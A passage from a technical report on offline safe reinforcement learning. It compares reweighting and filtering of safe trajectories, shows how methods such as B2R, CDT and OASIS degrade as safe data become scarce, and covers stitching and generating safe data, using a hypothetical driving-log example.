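$$p'=\frac{\bar pW}{\bar pW+1-\bar p}$$

at each step. The table shows its chance of completing the corridor without a risky action.

| Steps | Plain clone | $W=20$ | $W=400$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 85% | 99% |
| 100 | about 0 | 21% | 92% |
| 1,000 | about 0 | about 0 | 45% |

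For a 95 percent chance of success, $W$ must be about 61 over 10 steps and about 6,200 over 1,000 steps. In practice, methods cap their weights to keep training stable. Haroon and Fleming used a cap of 20 in most of their own tests. Weights that depend only on the state do not help, because both actions lead to the same next state and receive the same weight.

Cloning only the zero-cost trajectories solves the problem at any length. The clone is perfectly safe unless the log contains no such trajectory. For $N$ trajectories, the probability of that is at most $(1-q)^N$, or roughly $e^{-qN}$, so the bound depends on $qN$, the expected number of expert trajectories. If each trajectory has a 1 percent chance of coming from the expert, selection fails at most 37 percent of the time with 100 trajectories and almost never with 1,000.

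The zero budget makes the example unusually strict. With $W=20$, the policy almost never completes 1,000 steps without a risky action, but its average cost is only about 15.5, compared with 240 for the plain clone. That would meet a budget of 20, so reweighting with a limited range of weights can be adequate when the budget allows some violations. Giving risky actions a weight of exactly zero would make the clone perfectly safe in this corridor, but this is harder on a road, where the action that causes a collision may come several seconds before the cost.

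### Tests with exact costs

The corridor shows that reweighting can fail, and Haroon and Fleming then tested whether it does on nine DSRL tasks, five with speed limits and four that require reaching a goal among hazards. They weighted each logged step by $\exp(A/\beta)$, where $A$ is the step's safety advantage, as estimated by a value function, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the weights more uneven. They then replaced the value function with exact values from the logged costs, so that errors in it could not be the cause of any failure.

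The policy met its budget on two of the nine tasks when the value was the exact cost of each state, and on one when it was the exact discounted future cost. On HalfCheetah, these two versions had average costs of 235 and 297, while the budget was 20 and a policy cloned from the whole log had a cost of 106. Cloning only the truly safe trajectories met the budget on eight of the nine tasks.

A value function trained only on judgments of which of two short clips was safer kept the reweighted policy within budget on seven tasks. Haroon and Fleming attribute its advantage to spreading the cost of a violation to nearby states, so that the value falls as a violation approaches. But the resulting policies sometimes did very little, earning a reward of 544 on HalfCheetah and 15 on Swimmer, compared with 2,170 and 119 for the policy cloned from the safe trajectories.

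These tests show that exact state values are not enough, but they don't rule out reweighting steps. Haroon and Fleming also tried a value based on each action's predicted consequences, trained on the full cost labels. Reweighting with this value met the budget on five of the nine tasks and earned a reward of 17.3 on CarGoal1, compared with 10.1 for the clone of the safe trajectories. FISOR, one of the safer methods on the complete benchmark logs, also weights single steps. It gives unsafe actions zero weight in feasible states, which avoids the corridor's limit on $W$.

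Reweighting failed on the harder navigation tasks, except for PointGoal1. Before running the tests, Haroon and Fleming had predicted that no choice of $\beta$ or of the weight cap would bring CarGoal2, PointGoal1 or PointGoal2 within their budget of 25. They were right about CarGoal2 and PointGoal2, where the lowest costs were 29.0 and 41.8. On PointGoal1, reducing $\beta$ from 3 to 0.3 and then 0.1 lowered the cost from 30.5 to 22.1 and then 16.4, but it also lowered the reward from 17.5 to 14.3 and then 10.8. Cloning selected whole trajectories gave a cost of 8.8 and a reward of 7.5. Reweighting was therefore better on this task for a user willing to use more of the budget, although both exact-cost versions exceeded the budget.

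Selecting parts of trajectories did not work well either. When Haroon and Fleming cloned short segments that were safe on their own, the policy met its budget on two of fifteen tasks. They argue that avoiding a hazard takes a sequence of actions over many steps, and that cutting a trajectory into segments breaks up that sequence. TraC also trains on segments for some tasks, as short as a quarter of a trajectory on the driving tasks, but it gives each segment the label of its whole trajectory.

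### Giving selected data to a stronger learner

Cloning is a weak way to use data once the worst trajectories are gone, so Haroon and Fleming retrained CDT on data selected with a learned safety score, without using the true cost of every trajectory. On four tasks (HalfCheetah, Walker2d, CarGoal1 and PointGoal1), a statistical test on a labelled sample supported the claim that at most 25 percent of the selected trajectories were unsafe. They trained CDT on three selections per task, with three runs per selection, and all 36 runs met the budget.

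CDT trained on the full log was already safe on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, so half of these runs are weaker evidence for selection than they seem. Training on the trajectories that their pipeline selected did improve safety on the two navigation tasks, where the cost budget was 25. CDT's average cost fell from 36.9 to 6.8 on CarGoal1 and from 36.8 to 5.4 on PointGoal1. Its reward also fell, from 26.1 to 7.5 and from 20.2 to 5.2, slightly below that of a behaviour-cloned policy. Since the average cost after selection was less than a third of the budget, the selection probably removed more high-reward behaviour than safety required.

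CDT was much more sensitive than cloning to the unsafe trajectories that remained. On PointGoal1, its average cost was between 5.4 and 7.3 when 12 to 24 percent of the selected trajectories were unsafe, and between 28.7 and 53.5 when 28 to 32 percent were. In the latter range, cloning's average cost was only 11.1 to 16.1. Haroon and Fleming explain that cloning averages over the data, so the safe majority outweighs the rest, while a model conditioned on high reward imitates the most rewarding trajectories, which are often unsafe. The selections also differed in size, so the unsafe fraction may not be the only cause.

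Filtering can also leave too little data. Haroon and Fleming gave the same selections to CPL, a method that learns a policy directly from comparisons between clips. CPL met the budget in all 27 runs on the other three tasks but in only one of nine on Walker2d. With the full log, its cost on Walker2d was already close to the budget of 20. Training on selections about a fifth the size of the log raised the average cost to between 35 and 63.

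Weighting can recover some reward if it is applied to whole trajectories after filtering. Haroon and Fleming resampled the selected trajectories to include those with higher reward more often. On HalfCheetah, this raised a cloned policy's reward from 2,104 to 2,271 with almost no cost. When at most 25 percent of the selected trajectories were unsafe, 39 of the 40 combinations they tested gave a safe policy. On a HalfCheetah selection with 34 percent unsafe trajectories, the strongest weighting gave a cost of 25.1, above the budget of 20, because it favoured high-reward trajectories that were also unsafe.

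### When the good trajectories are missing

In 2023, Hong and colleagues used reweighting in ordinary offline reinforcement learning, for imbalanced datasets with a few high-reward trajectories and many poor ones. The weights keep the policy close to the good trajectories rather than to the whole log. In *OASIS*, Yao and colleagues tested reweighting with a cost budget. It worked when the log covered the full range of rewards and costs but failed on tempting data.

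Weights can only emphasise trajectories that the log contains. Suppose the company gives half of the total weight to its 240 safe drives. Each then counts about 3.2 times as much as an unsafe drive, and the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, falls from 1,000 to the equivalent of about 730 equally weighted drives. If it instead gives half of the weight to the 12 drives that are both safe and quick, each counts about 82 times as much as any other drive, and the effective sample size falls to about 47. The policy then depends heavily on the details of those 12 drives.

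## How fast does performance fall as safe data are removed?

Researchers measure how fast a method degrades by retraining it on smaller and smaller amounts of data and recording its reward and cost each time. They have published few of these degradation curves, and most vary the number of safe trajectories or the size of the whole dataset. These curves show little about the effect of the proportion of safe trajectories, which determines how strongly the dataset biases a policy towards unsafe behaviour.

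### Three ways to thin a log

Safe-only removal deletes safe trajectories and keeps every unsafe one. Replacement swaps safe trajectories for unsafe ones, so the log stays the same size. Proportional thinning deletes safe and unsafe trajectories at the same rate. The company's log has 1,000 drives, of which 240 are safe at a budget of 20. The table applies each method to this log until a tenth of the safe drives remain. The last column assumes, as before, that each safe drive has a cost of 10 and each unsafe drive has a cost of 60.

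| Log | Safe drives | Unsafe drives | Safe share | Expected cost of a perfect clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 240 | 760 | 24% | 48.0 |
| After safe-only removal | 24 | 760 | 3.1% | 58.5 |
| After replacement | 24 | 976 | 2.4% | 58.8 |
| After proportional thinning | 24 | 76 | 24% | 48.0 |

All three methods leave 24 safe drives, so estimates of the reward and cost of safe driving become about 3.2 times less precise. Safe-only removal and replacement also lower the safe share of the log, while proportional thinning does not. Safe-only removal and replacement give nearly the same safe share here because most of the log was already unsafe. In a log with 900 safe drives out of 1,000, cutting the safe drives to 90 would leave a safe share of 47 percent after safe-only removal and 9 percent after replacement.

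None of the three thinning methods changes only the share of safe drives. The number of safe drives is that share times the size of the log, so if the size is fixed, the share and the number fall together. Isolating the effect of the share would require comparing two thinned logs with the same number of safe drives, such as the 1,000-drive log left by replacement and the 100-drive log left by proportional thinning.

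Methods such as BC-Safe and B2R discard unsafe trajectories before training, so all three kinds of thinning give them the same training data if the same safe trajectories remain. Their degradation curves therefore show only the effect of the number of safe trajectories.

Performance also depends on which safe trajectories are removed. If the company deletes 90 percent of its safe drives at random, it will probably keep one or two of the 12 that are both safe and quick. If it deletes only those 12, it still has 228 safe drives, but none that shows how to drive quickly within the budget. Tempting datasets come from this kind of targeted deletion.

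Like replacement, tightening the cost budget lowers the number and share of safe trajectories in a log of fixed size, but it also makes the task harder. The table groups the published experiments by what they changed.

| Experiment | What changed | Safe count | Safe share of the training data | Size of the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B2R on samples of the safe data (Su and colleagues) | Safe trajectories removed after filtering | Falls | Stays at 100% | Falls |
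| Density experiment (Liu and colleagues) | Whole log thinned | Falls | Not reported | Falls |
| Tempting datasets (Liu and colleagues, Yao and colleagues) | Rewarding low-cost trajectories removed | Falls | Not reported | Falls |
| Tighter budgets (Su and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues) | Fewer trajectories count as safe | Falls | Falls, unless the method filters | Fixed |

### B2R with 5 to 100 percent of the safe data

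The clearest published curve comes from Su and colleagues (2025), who retrained B2R on samples of 5, 20, 50 and 100 percent of the safe trajectories. B2R trains a sequence model on safe trajectories alone. The experiments used four tasks, two of which (easysparse and mediummean) involve driving, with a budget of 10, three random seeds and 20 evaluation episodes. Each cell gives normalised reward, then normalised cost.

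| Task | 100% | 50% | 20% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.64 / 0.80 | 0.61 / 0.88 | 0.59 / 2.50 |
| DroneCircle | 0.57 / 0.34 | 0.53 / 0.26 | 0.44 / 0.78 | 0.37 / 2.37 |
| easysparse | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.59 / 0.00 | 0.66 / 0.63 | 0.60 / 0.27 |
| mediummean | 0.75 / 0.06 | 0.42 / 0.09 | 0.43 / 2.57 | 0.35 / 0.33 |

Su and colleagues' conclusion that B2R has a "graceful degradation profile" holds down to half of the safe data, where all four policies met the budget. Only three met it with 20 percent of the data, and two with 5 percent. The violations were large. With 5 percent, the BallCircle and DroneCircle policies had average costs of about 25 and 24 against a budget of 10, and with 20 percent, the mediummean policy averaged about 26.

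Strictly speaking, only easysparse degraded gracefully, and its reward hardly fell. BallCircle and DroneCircle were closer to brittle: their rewards declined gradually at every step, but their costs stayed below the budget until the last step, then roughly tripled. On BallCircle, that last step lowered reward only from 0.61 to 0.59 but raised cost to two and a half times the budget, so someone monitoring only reward could have missed the violation.

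On mediummean, removing half of the data cut reward from 0.75 to 0.42, and reward then stayed between 0.35 and 0.43 as more was removed. Cost was far over budget with 20 percent of the data but well within it with 5 percent.

The 100 percent column is not quite comparable with the others, because its figures for BallCircle and DroneCircle match the averages over budgets of 10, 20 and 40 that Su and colleagues report in their main results. Elsewhere they report a reward of 0.65 and a cost of 0.81 for B2R on BallCircle at a budget of 10. Using that cost, the BallCircle costs for 100, 50, 20 and 5 percent of the data are 0.81, 0.80, 0.88 and 2.50. Cost was therefore almost flat until the sample shrank from 20 to 5 percent, and the final jump looks more abrupt than it does with the uncorrected figure.

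B2R trained only on trajectories with a total cost of at most 10, so faithfully imitating them can't explain an average cost of 25. The policies must have drifted into situations that their few training episodes did not cover, a distribution shift that affects cloning in general.

Reward probably declined more gently because random sampling removes the best trajectories gradually. When a sample contains $n$ of the original $N$ safe trajectories, the best one left has an expected rank of

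$$\frac{N+1}{n+1}$$

in the original order of reward. Haroon and Fleming's figures imply that BallCircle has about 86 safe trajectories at a budget of 10. The best one left would rank about second on average in a half sample, fifth in a 20 percent sample and 17th in a 5 percent sample. A policy that imitates the best surviving trajectory therefore loses reward slowly, as long as the top 17 or so earn similar amounts.

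### The same results by number of trajectories

Su and colleagues do not report the number of safe trajectories in each task, so a sample of 5 percent is hard to interpret. Only BallCircle's safe share is known from other work. The share for the other three tasks can be roughly estimated because the density filter in DSRL spreads trajectories fairly evenly over the range of costs. If the spread were perfectly even, the safe share would be the budget divided by the highest cost in the log, which Liu and colleagues list for every task.

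The estimate is within four percentage points of the safe share given earlier in this report for BallRun, BallCircle, CarCircle and HopperVelocity, but it is too low by a factor of nearly two for CarRun and nearly four for DroneRun. The counts below for DroneCircle, easysparse and mediummean could be wrong by similar factors. Each cell gives the estimated number of safe trajectories, then B2R's normalised cost, with the corrected value for BallCircle.

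| Task | 100% | 50% | 20% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 86 / 0.81 | 43 / 0.80 | 17 / 0.88 | 4 / 2.50 |
| DroneCircle | 192 / 0.34 | 96 / 0.26 | 38 / 0.78 | 10 / 2.37 |
| easysparse | 118 / 0.26 | 59 / 0.00 | 24 / 0.63 | 6 / 0.27 |
| mediummean | 200 / 0.06 | 100 / 0.09 | 40 / 2.57 | 10 / 0.33 |

On these estimates, every policy trained on more than about 40 safe trajectories met the budget, and three of the eight trained on 40 or fewer did not. B2R does not fail at the same number on every task, since it was safe with about six safe trajectories on easysparse but unsafe with about 40 on mediummean.

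The BallCircle policy that failed had learned from about 800 steps, in roughly four episodes of 200 steps each. B2R trains for 100,000 updates on batches of 2,048 examples, so each batch would contain every one of those steps more than twice on average. With so much repetition, a neural network can memorise the episodes without learning what to do when the ball is slightly out of position. The policy still kept most of its reward, which is surprising given how little data it had.

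B2R plausibly holds up with as few as 17 safe trajectories because it learns from all of them. Su and colleagues distinguish boundary supervision, which learns from trajectories whose cost is close to the budget, from region supervision, which learns from all trajectories below it. B2R uses region supervision. If BallCircle's 86 safe trajectories were spread evenly between costs of 0 and 10, about nine would have a cost between 9 and 10, and a 20 percent sample would contain about two of them. B2R would still learn from all 17 trajectories in the sample.

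Su and colleagues say that region supervision makes B2R less sensitive to scarcity than methods that rely on the boundary, but they did not train any other method on the reduced samples. Testing this claim would require comparing B2R with CDT or BC-Safe on the same samples. BC-Safe might have degraded just as slowly, because plain cloning of the safe trajectories also uses the whole region.

### Thinning the whole log

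In 2023, Liu and colleagues used a density filter to thin whole DSRL datasets into smaller versions, then trained several baseline methods on each. For most methods, cost fell as the dataset grew. The safety of BCQ-Lag and CPQ depended noticeably on dataset size, while CDT was robust to sparse data.

This is the closest published experiment to proportional thinning, but a density filter removes trajectories from crowded parts of the cost-reward plot, so it changes the safe share if safe trajectories are more or less crowded than unsafe ones. Suppose the company divides its plot into small squares and keeps at most 20 drives from each. If the 240 safe drives are in two squares of 120 each, and the 760 unsafe drives are in 38 squares of 20 each, the filter keeps 40 safe drives and all 760 unsafe ones. The safe share drops from 24 to 5 percent. If the safe drives are instead in 24 squares of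 10 each, lowering the limit to 10 keeps all of them and half of the unsafe drives, and the safe share rises to 39 percent.

Liu and colleagues averaged their curves over groups of tasks and did not report the share of safe trajectories at each dataset size. Their experiment can show that BCQ-Lag and CPQ need more data than CDT, but it can't separate the effect of having fewer trajectories from the effect of a change in the mix of safe and unsafe ones.

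The sensitivity of BCQ-Lag and CPQ makes sense because both rely on a cost critic. The critic learns partly from its own estimates for later states, so an error in one state spreads to earlier ones. With a smaller dataset, it also has to extrapolate for more actions. Liu and colleagues identify estimating safety accurately as the main difficulty for this family of methods.

FISOR also learns values from the log, but it does not use a cost budget. Zheng and colleagues warn that a small log could hurt its performance. They suggest that further training in the real environment could make up for this, but a company that can't experiment on the road doesn't have that option. Yao and colleagues claim that OASIS, which trains an ordinary offline method on generated trajectories, is highly data-efficient. OASIS could have plenty of safe training data even if the log contains few safe trajectories,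 but its generator must still learn from the log.

### Why CDT tolerates small logs but not tempting ones

CDT stays steady on small logs but exceeded the budget on five of six tasks with tempting data. It has no critic, so a smaller log does not cause errors that spread from one state to the next. The model can still follow a request for high reward and low cost if some trajectories with both remain, but the tempting datasets lack those trajectories.

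The density filter may also have protected CDT. Trajectories that are both safe and highly rewarding are usually rare, so they lie in an uncrowded part of the plot, where the filter removes little. Random thinning would not spare them in this way. If the company kept a random tenth of its log, the chance of losing all 12 of its safe and quick drives would be about $0.9^{12}$, or 28 percent. CDT would then train on a tempting dataset, but otherwise it would still have at least one good example to imitate. Its results could therefore vary widely between samples, and an average over many samples would hide this.

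CDT can also fail to lower its cost in response to a lower target, even when trained on a complete log. Su and colleagues trained versions of CDT with the target cost set to 70, 80, 90 and 100 percent of the budget and averaged the results over three budgets. On CarCircle, lowering the target from 100 to 70 percent reduced normalised cost from 0.90 to 0.61 with almost no loss of reward. On mediummean, cost stayed between 1.85 and 1.97 at every target. B2R had a cost of 0.63 on mediummean and earned slightly more reward than any version of CDT, so the log does contain useful safe behaviour. CDT's problem there was how it used the safe data, and adding more of the same data might not have helped.

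### Making safe data scarce by tightening the budget

Results at tighter budgets give limited evidence of how performance changes when the safe share of a dataset falls but its size stays the same. Su and colleagues report results for separate B2R policies at budgets of 40, 20, 10 and 5 on two of the tasks above. The table gives normalised reward and cost, with the average cost per episode in brackets.

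| Cost budget | BallCircle | easysparse |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.65 / 0.16 (6.4) | 0.89 / 0.81 (32.4) |
| 20 | 0.70 / 0.79 (15.8) | 0.80 / 1.08 (21.6) |
| 10 | 0.65 / 0.81 (8.1) | 0.63 / 0.26 (2.6) |
| 5 | 0.60 / 0.98 (4.9) | 0.60 / 0.00 (0.0) |

If costs were evenly spread, tightening the budget from 40 to 5 would cut the number of safe trajectories by a factor of eight. B2R handled the tighter budgets fairly well. On easysparse, it lost about a third of its reward and had no cost at a budget of 5, although it slightly exceeded the budget of 20. On BallCircle, its reward changed little, but its cost at a budget of 5 was 98 percent of the limit. With three training runs, a 2 percent margin is too small to establish safety.

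Su and colleagues compared B2R with FISOR on six tasks under similarly strict limits, with budgets of 5 for the BulletSafetyGym and driving tasks and 10 for the speed-limit task AntVelocity. Both methods met the budget on all six, and B2R earned 0.05 to 0.35 more reward on each. But FISOR stayed much further below the budget. Its normalised cost on BallCircle and AntVelocity was zero, compared with 0.98 and 0.99 for B2R.

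Other methods respond less predictably to a stricter cost limit. Zheng and colleagues tested several methods at three cost limits in three environments and found that most methods with an average-cost constraint were highly sensitive to the limit. In some cases, a stricter limit led to a higher final cost. Scarcer safe data could be one reason, since fewer trajectories in the dataset meet a stricter limit. But a stricter limit also changes the penalty that the method applies during training, and these results don't show which effect was responsible.

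Tightening the budget also changes which behaviour counts as safe. On the driving tasks, B2R's normalised cost rose when Su and colleagues moved from the strictest budget to the middle one, then fell at the loosest. They suggest that filtering at the strictest budget excludes so many costly drives that the remaining ones tend to be unusually cautious. Removing safe trajectories at random would not have this effect, so tests that tighten the budget can overstate a method's robustness to scarcity.

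### What three training runs can hide

The B2R table averages each result over three training runs and gives no standard deviations. On mediummean, the normalised cost is 0.06, 0.09, 2.57 and 0.33 as the data shrink. A single bad run could have lifted the 2.57 average over the budget while the other two runs were safe.

However, a single bad run doesn't fully explain the spike at 20 percent. A normalised cost of 2.57 at a budget of 10 means that the three runs' average costs add up to about 77. The costliest drive in the mediummean log has a cost of 50. Unless one policy was worse on average than that drive, the other two runs' costs add up to at least 27, so at least one of them was also over budget. This argument doesn't work for the failures on BallCircle and DroneCircle, because their logs include costs of up to 80 and 100, so a single very bad run could account for either.

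Su and colleagues also do not say whether the three runs used different samples of the safe data. If all three used the same 20 percent, and it happened to lack some important kind of drive, all three would have been affected. The spike would then be due to that sample, and a different 20 percent might have given a safe policy. The 5 percent sample could have happened to include such drives.

A rough test shows how much weight the table can bear. Three of its 16 results are over budget, and all three are among the eight with the least data. If the amount of data made no difference and the violations were scattered at random, the chance of this would be

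$$\binom{8}{3}\Big/\binom{16}{3}=\frac{56}{560}=10\%.$$

This is modest evidence that scarcity caused the violations. The evidence that scarcity lowered reward is slightly stronger, since on every task reward was lower with 5 percent of the data than with all of it. If reward were equally likely to be higher or lower on each task, that would happen about 6 percent of the time.

In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, CDT's costs on HopperVelocity show a similar pattern, exceeding the budget at 20 percent but not at 10. Such spikes in two separate studies suggest that methods fail inconsistently near the edge of their data. Three-run averages may therefore rise and fall by chance alone, and the proportion of runs that exceed the budget would be a better measure than the average cost.

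Results for the same method can also differ substantially between experiments on complete logs. On mediummean, Liu and colleagues found that CDT had a normalised cost of 0.75 and a reward of 0.45, while Su and colleagues, in the experiment with lower target costs, obtained a cost of 1.92 and a reward of 0.81 for ordinary CDT. Both averages cover three budgets and three seeds. The 1.17 difference in cost is larger than many of the changes in degradation curves, so comparing one paper's full-data result with another's thinned-data result could be badly misleading.

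Averaging over budgets also hides failures. B2R's costs on easysparse at budgets of 10, 20 and 40 average 0.72, which looks safe, but the policy for the budget of 20 exceeded its limit. The average gives only a third of the weight to the tightest budget, where safe data are scarcest.

Averaging over tasks produces curves that no individual task follows. Across the four B2R tasks, the average normalised cost is 0.31 with all the data, 0.29 with half, 1.22 with 20 percent and 1.37 with 5 percent. Only mediummean failed at 20 percent. The average rises only slightly at 5 percent because mediummean recovered while BallCircle and DroneCircle failed. The density experiment by Liu and colleagues averages over many more tasks and three budgets, so its curves could hide similar changes.

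### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to hold dataset size fixed, replace safe trajectories with unsafe ones in steps, and retrain several methods at each step. The 2026 comparison of CDT and RCDT comes closest, but it covers only those two related methods. The experiments on tempting datasets compare more methods, but at only one level of scarcity.

DroneRun, a task in the existing benchmark, has enough data for such a test, with about 560 safe and 1,430 unsafe trajectories at a budget of 10. A researcher could fix the log at 1,000 trajectories and reduce the safe ones from 500 to 250, 100, 50 and 25, replacing them with unsafe ones. The safe share would fall from 50 to 2.5 percent. For comparison, a second set of logs would have the same five safe counts but a constant safe share of 50 percent, so the logs would shrink from 1,000 trajectories to 50. If a method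 did equally well on both sets, the safe share would not affect it, and any decline would come from the count. If it did worse on the logs of fixed size, the extra unsafe data would be the cause.

Ten random samples at each of the five counts would allow an estimate of how often a method fails, as well as its average cost. That would take 100 training runs per method, or 90 if the two sets shared the log with 500 safe trajectories. Su and colleagues report that B2R took about two hours per task to train on one consumer graphics card, and CDT took a similar time. If that is the time for a single run, the whole test would take about eight days per method on one such card.

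## Can missing safe trajectories be generated or collected?

Filtering and reweighting can use only the safe trajectories already in the log. If there are too few, the company in the driving example could add more by generating artificial drives from the log or by recording real ones. Generation can help because most unsafe drives contain long stretches of safe driving. But a generator can't reliably produce behaviour that no logged driver came close to. New recordings can supply that behaviour if someone can make them safely.

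### Stitching safe pieces together

Stitching combines parts of different trajectories into behaviour that no single trajectory shows. Suppose one driver merges safely onto a motorway but hits a bollard while parking, and another scrapes a lorry while merging but parks safely. Both drives are unsafe at a budget of zero, but the first driver's merge followed by the second driver's parking makes a safe drive.

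Stitching could greatly increase the amount of usable data. Suppose every drive has five stretches, and each is free of violations half the time, independently of the others. Only $0.5^5$, or about 3 percent, of drives are safe from start to finish. A log of 100 drives would then contain about three fully safe drives, but about 50 safe examples of each stretch.

Safe segments can be joined only if one ends in about the same state as the next begins. If every safe merge in the log starts at 60 km/h and every safe drive up the slip road ends at 90, the log has no example of how to get from one to the other. A segment may also look safe only because it ends just before a crash. This may be one reason why cloning short safe segments worked so badly for Haroon and Fleming.

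Whether a method can stitch depends on how it links an action to later costs. A cost critic adds the cost of the current step to its estimate for the next state, and that estimate draws on every trajectory that passed through similar states. It can therefore learn that a merge was safe even if the driver later hit a bollard, because other drivers parked without trouble. CDT instead takes each cost label from a single trajectory. If a drive has no violations in its first 200 steps and 60 in its last 100, CDT labels each of the first 200 steps with a remaining cost of 60. It therefore learns to take those actions when the user allows a cost of 60, not 20.

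Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GAS*, changed these labels so that a sequence model could stitch. GAS (Goal-Assisted Stitching) labels each step with the reward and cost up to every later step $\Gamma$, not only up to the end of the trajectory:

$$(s_t,a_t)\ \rightarrow\ \Big\{\Big(s_t,\ a_t,\ \sum_{k=t}^{\Gamma}r_k,\ \sum_{k=t}^{\Gamma}c_k\Big)\ :\ \Gamma=t,\dots,T\Big\}.$$

A drive of 300 steps then gives 45,150 labelled examples instead of 300. In the drive above, the first step receives 200 labels with zero cost.

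GAS also uses the logged data to estimate the highest reward achievable from a state within the remaining budget, and uses this estimate as the target instead of the user's guess. Because a rare lucky step could inflate the estimate, GAS averages over the upper part of the distribution instead of taking the maximum. Averaging may be a drawback when safe data are scarce, because GAS cannot distinguish a lucky step from a safe and rewarding one that is rare because few careful drivers were recorded.

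Liu and colleagues tested GAS against eight other methods on 12 tasks. They report better safety at tight cost limits, which are only an indirect test of scarcity, and 6 percent better performance at loose ones.

A similar problem arises when a task has several budgets, because a trajectory must meet all of them to be safe. If 24 percent of trajectories meet each of three budgets independently, only about 1.4 percent meet all three. *CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate model for each constraint to predict the achievable reward, then combines the predictions to guide a single policy. In the paper's tests, CDT severely violated the constraints when given combinations of budgets outside the range of its training data.

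### How OASIS generates safe data

OASIS (Yao et al., 2024) generates a new dataset and trains an ordinary offline method on it. It first trains a diffusion model on sequences of 32 consecutive states from the log, including unsafe ones. The model learns to remove noise added to each sequence, given that sequence's reward and cost. Training hides the reward and cost in a quarter of the examples, so the model also learns what logged behaviour looks like in general.

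To generate a sequence, OASIS takes a starting state from the log, fills the other 31 positions with noise and removes the noise in 20 steps. At each step $k$, it combines two predictions of the noise in the current sequence $x_k$:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_k,\varnothing)+w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_k,y)-\epsilon_\theta(x_k,\varnothing)\big],\qquad y=[\hat C,\hat R].$$

The prediction with $\varnothing$ is not conditioned on reward or cost, while the one with $y$ is conditioned on a requested cost $\hat C$ and reward $\hat R$. The difference between them points from typical logged behaviour towards the request, and OASIS doubles it by setting $w=2$. The budget determines $\hat C$, and the user chooses $\hat R$ after looking at the range of rewards in the log.

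The diffusion model produces only states. An inverse dynamics model, trained on the log to predict the action that leads from one state to the next, supplies the actions. Two more learned models predict the reward and cost of each step. Each sequence gives 31 labelled transitions, and BCQ-Lag trains on the generated dataset. BCQ-Lag's regulariser pulls the policy towards its training data, which helps if those data are now mostly safe.

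Errors in the cost labels could undo some of this benefit. If the cost model's predictions are 0.02 too low at every step, they underestimate the cost of a 300-step episode by 6, which is 30 percent of a budget of 20.

### How scarcity affects the generator

Yao and colleagues bound how far the trained policy $\pi$ can exceed the budget $\kappa$. The bound is the total-variation bound on the cost gap, applied to the generated data:

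$$V_c^{\pi}-\kappa\ \le\ \frac{2c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(\tilde{\mathcal O}\big(\varepsilon_{\text{score}}\sqrt K\big)+b(d^*,L,K)+\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{inv}}}{2}}+\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{reg}}}{2}}\right).$$

Here $K$ is the number of denoising steps, and $d^*$ is the distribution of states that the best safe policy visits. The term $\varepsilon_{\text{score}}$ is the generator's error in reproducing that distribution, $\varepsilon_{\text{inv}}$ is the difference between the recovered actions and those of the best safe policy, and $\varepsilon_{\text{reg}}$ is how far the trained policy departs from the generated data. The term $b$ depends on $K$ and on the shape of $d^*$, and $L$ describes how smooth $d^*$ is.

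Scarce safe data should increase $\varepsilon_{\text{score}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{inv}}$, because both are averages over the states that the best safe policy visits. Average training error over the whole log can be low even when errors in those states are large. The generator's error there may grow more slowly than a filter-based method's, since unsafe drives also pass through some of the same states. The inverse dynamics model may degrade least, because a car responds to the steering wheel in the same way whether the driver is careful or reckless. Scarcity should have little effect on $\varepsilon_{\text{reg}}$, which depends mostly on the strength of BCQ-Lag's regulariser.

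The theorem also assumes that some request $y$ makes the generated states resemble those of the best safe policy. This raises the same difficulty that CDT has with tempting data, but on a smaller scale, because a log may contain many safe, quick stretches of 32 steps even if it has few safe, quick drives.

In practice, the bound is too loose to certify a policy. Ignoring constant factors, the proof includes in $b$ a term of at least $L\sqrt{|\mathcal S|K}$, where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of values that describe a state and $K$ is the number of denoising steps. A BallCircle state has eight values, so with 20 denoising steps and $L=1$, the value for a standard normal distribution, the term is about 12.6, while the distance being bounded can't exceed 1. The proof also averages the policy's departure from the generated data over the states that the best safe policy visits, but the assumption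 limits the average only over the generated states. The two averages are close only if the generated states already resemble those that the best safe policy visits.

### Results on tempting data

The table gives normalised reward, then normalised cost, on the six tempting datasets at a cost budget of 20. The middle column shows results for the OASIS learner with a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), an older type of generative model, in place of the diffusion model. The last column shows the method with the highest reward among the others that met the budget.

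| Task | OASIS | BCQ-Lag on CVAE data | Best other method within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.28 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 1.40 | FISOR, 0.17 / 0.04 |
| CarRun | 0.85 / 0.02 | 0.88 / 0.00 | CDT, 0.96 / 0.67 |
| DroneRun | 0.13 / 0.79 | 0.21 / 2.80 | None |
| BallCircle | 0.70 / 0.45 | 0.49 / 1.39 | CPQ, 0.39 / 0.73 |
| CarCircle | 0.76 / 0.89 | 0.60 / 1.77 | CPQ, 0.64 / 0.12 |
| DroneCircle | 0.60 / 0.25 | 0.01 / 3.31 | FISOR, 0.49 / 0.02 |

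OASIS met the budget on average in all six tasks, while BCQ-Lag, trained directly on the same logs, met it in none. Both use the same learner, so the improvement comes from the data. However, OASIS earned less reward than BCQ-Lag on every task. The gap ranged from 0.03 on CarCircle to 0.63 on DroneRun, where the OASIS policy achieved very little. On CarRun, OASIS also earned less than three other methods that met the budget.

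The averages also hide some unsafe policies. The standard deviation of the cost over three runs was 0.59 on CarCircle and 0.54 on DroneRun. Given those averages, it could have been at most about 0.2 and 0.4 if all three runs had met the budget, so at least one run on each task must have exceeded it.

Yao and colleagues found that the CVAE's trajectories were almost the same as the original ones, whatever reward and cost they requested, so generated data are not automatically safer than the logged data. With the diffusion model, a low-cost request on CarCircle moved the generated positions inside the safety boundary, and a high-reward request moved them closer to the circle the car has to follow.

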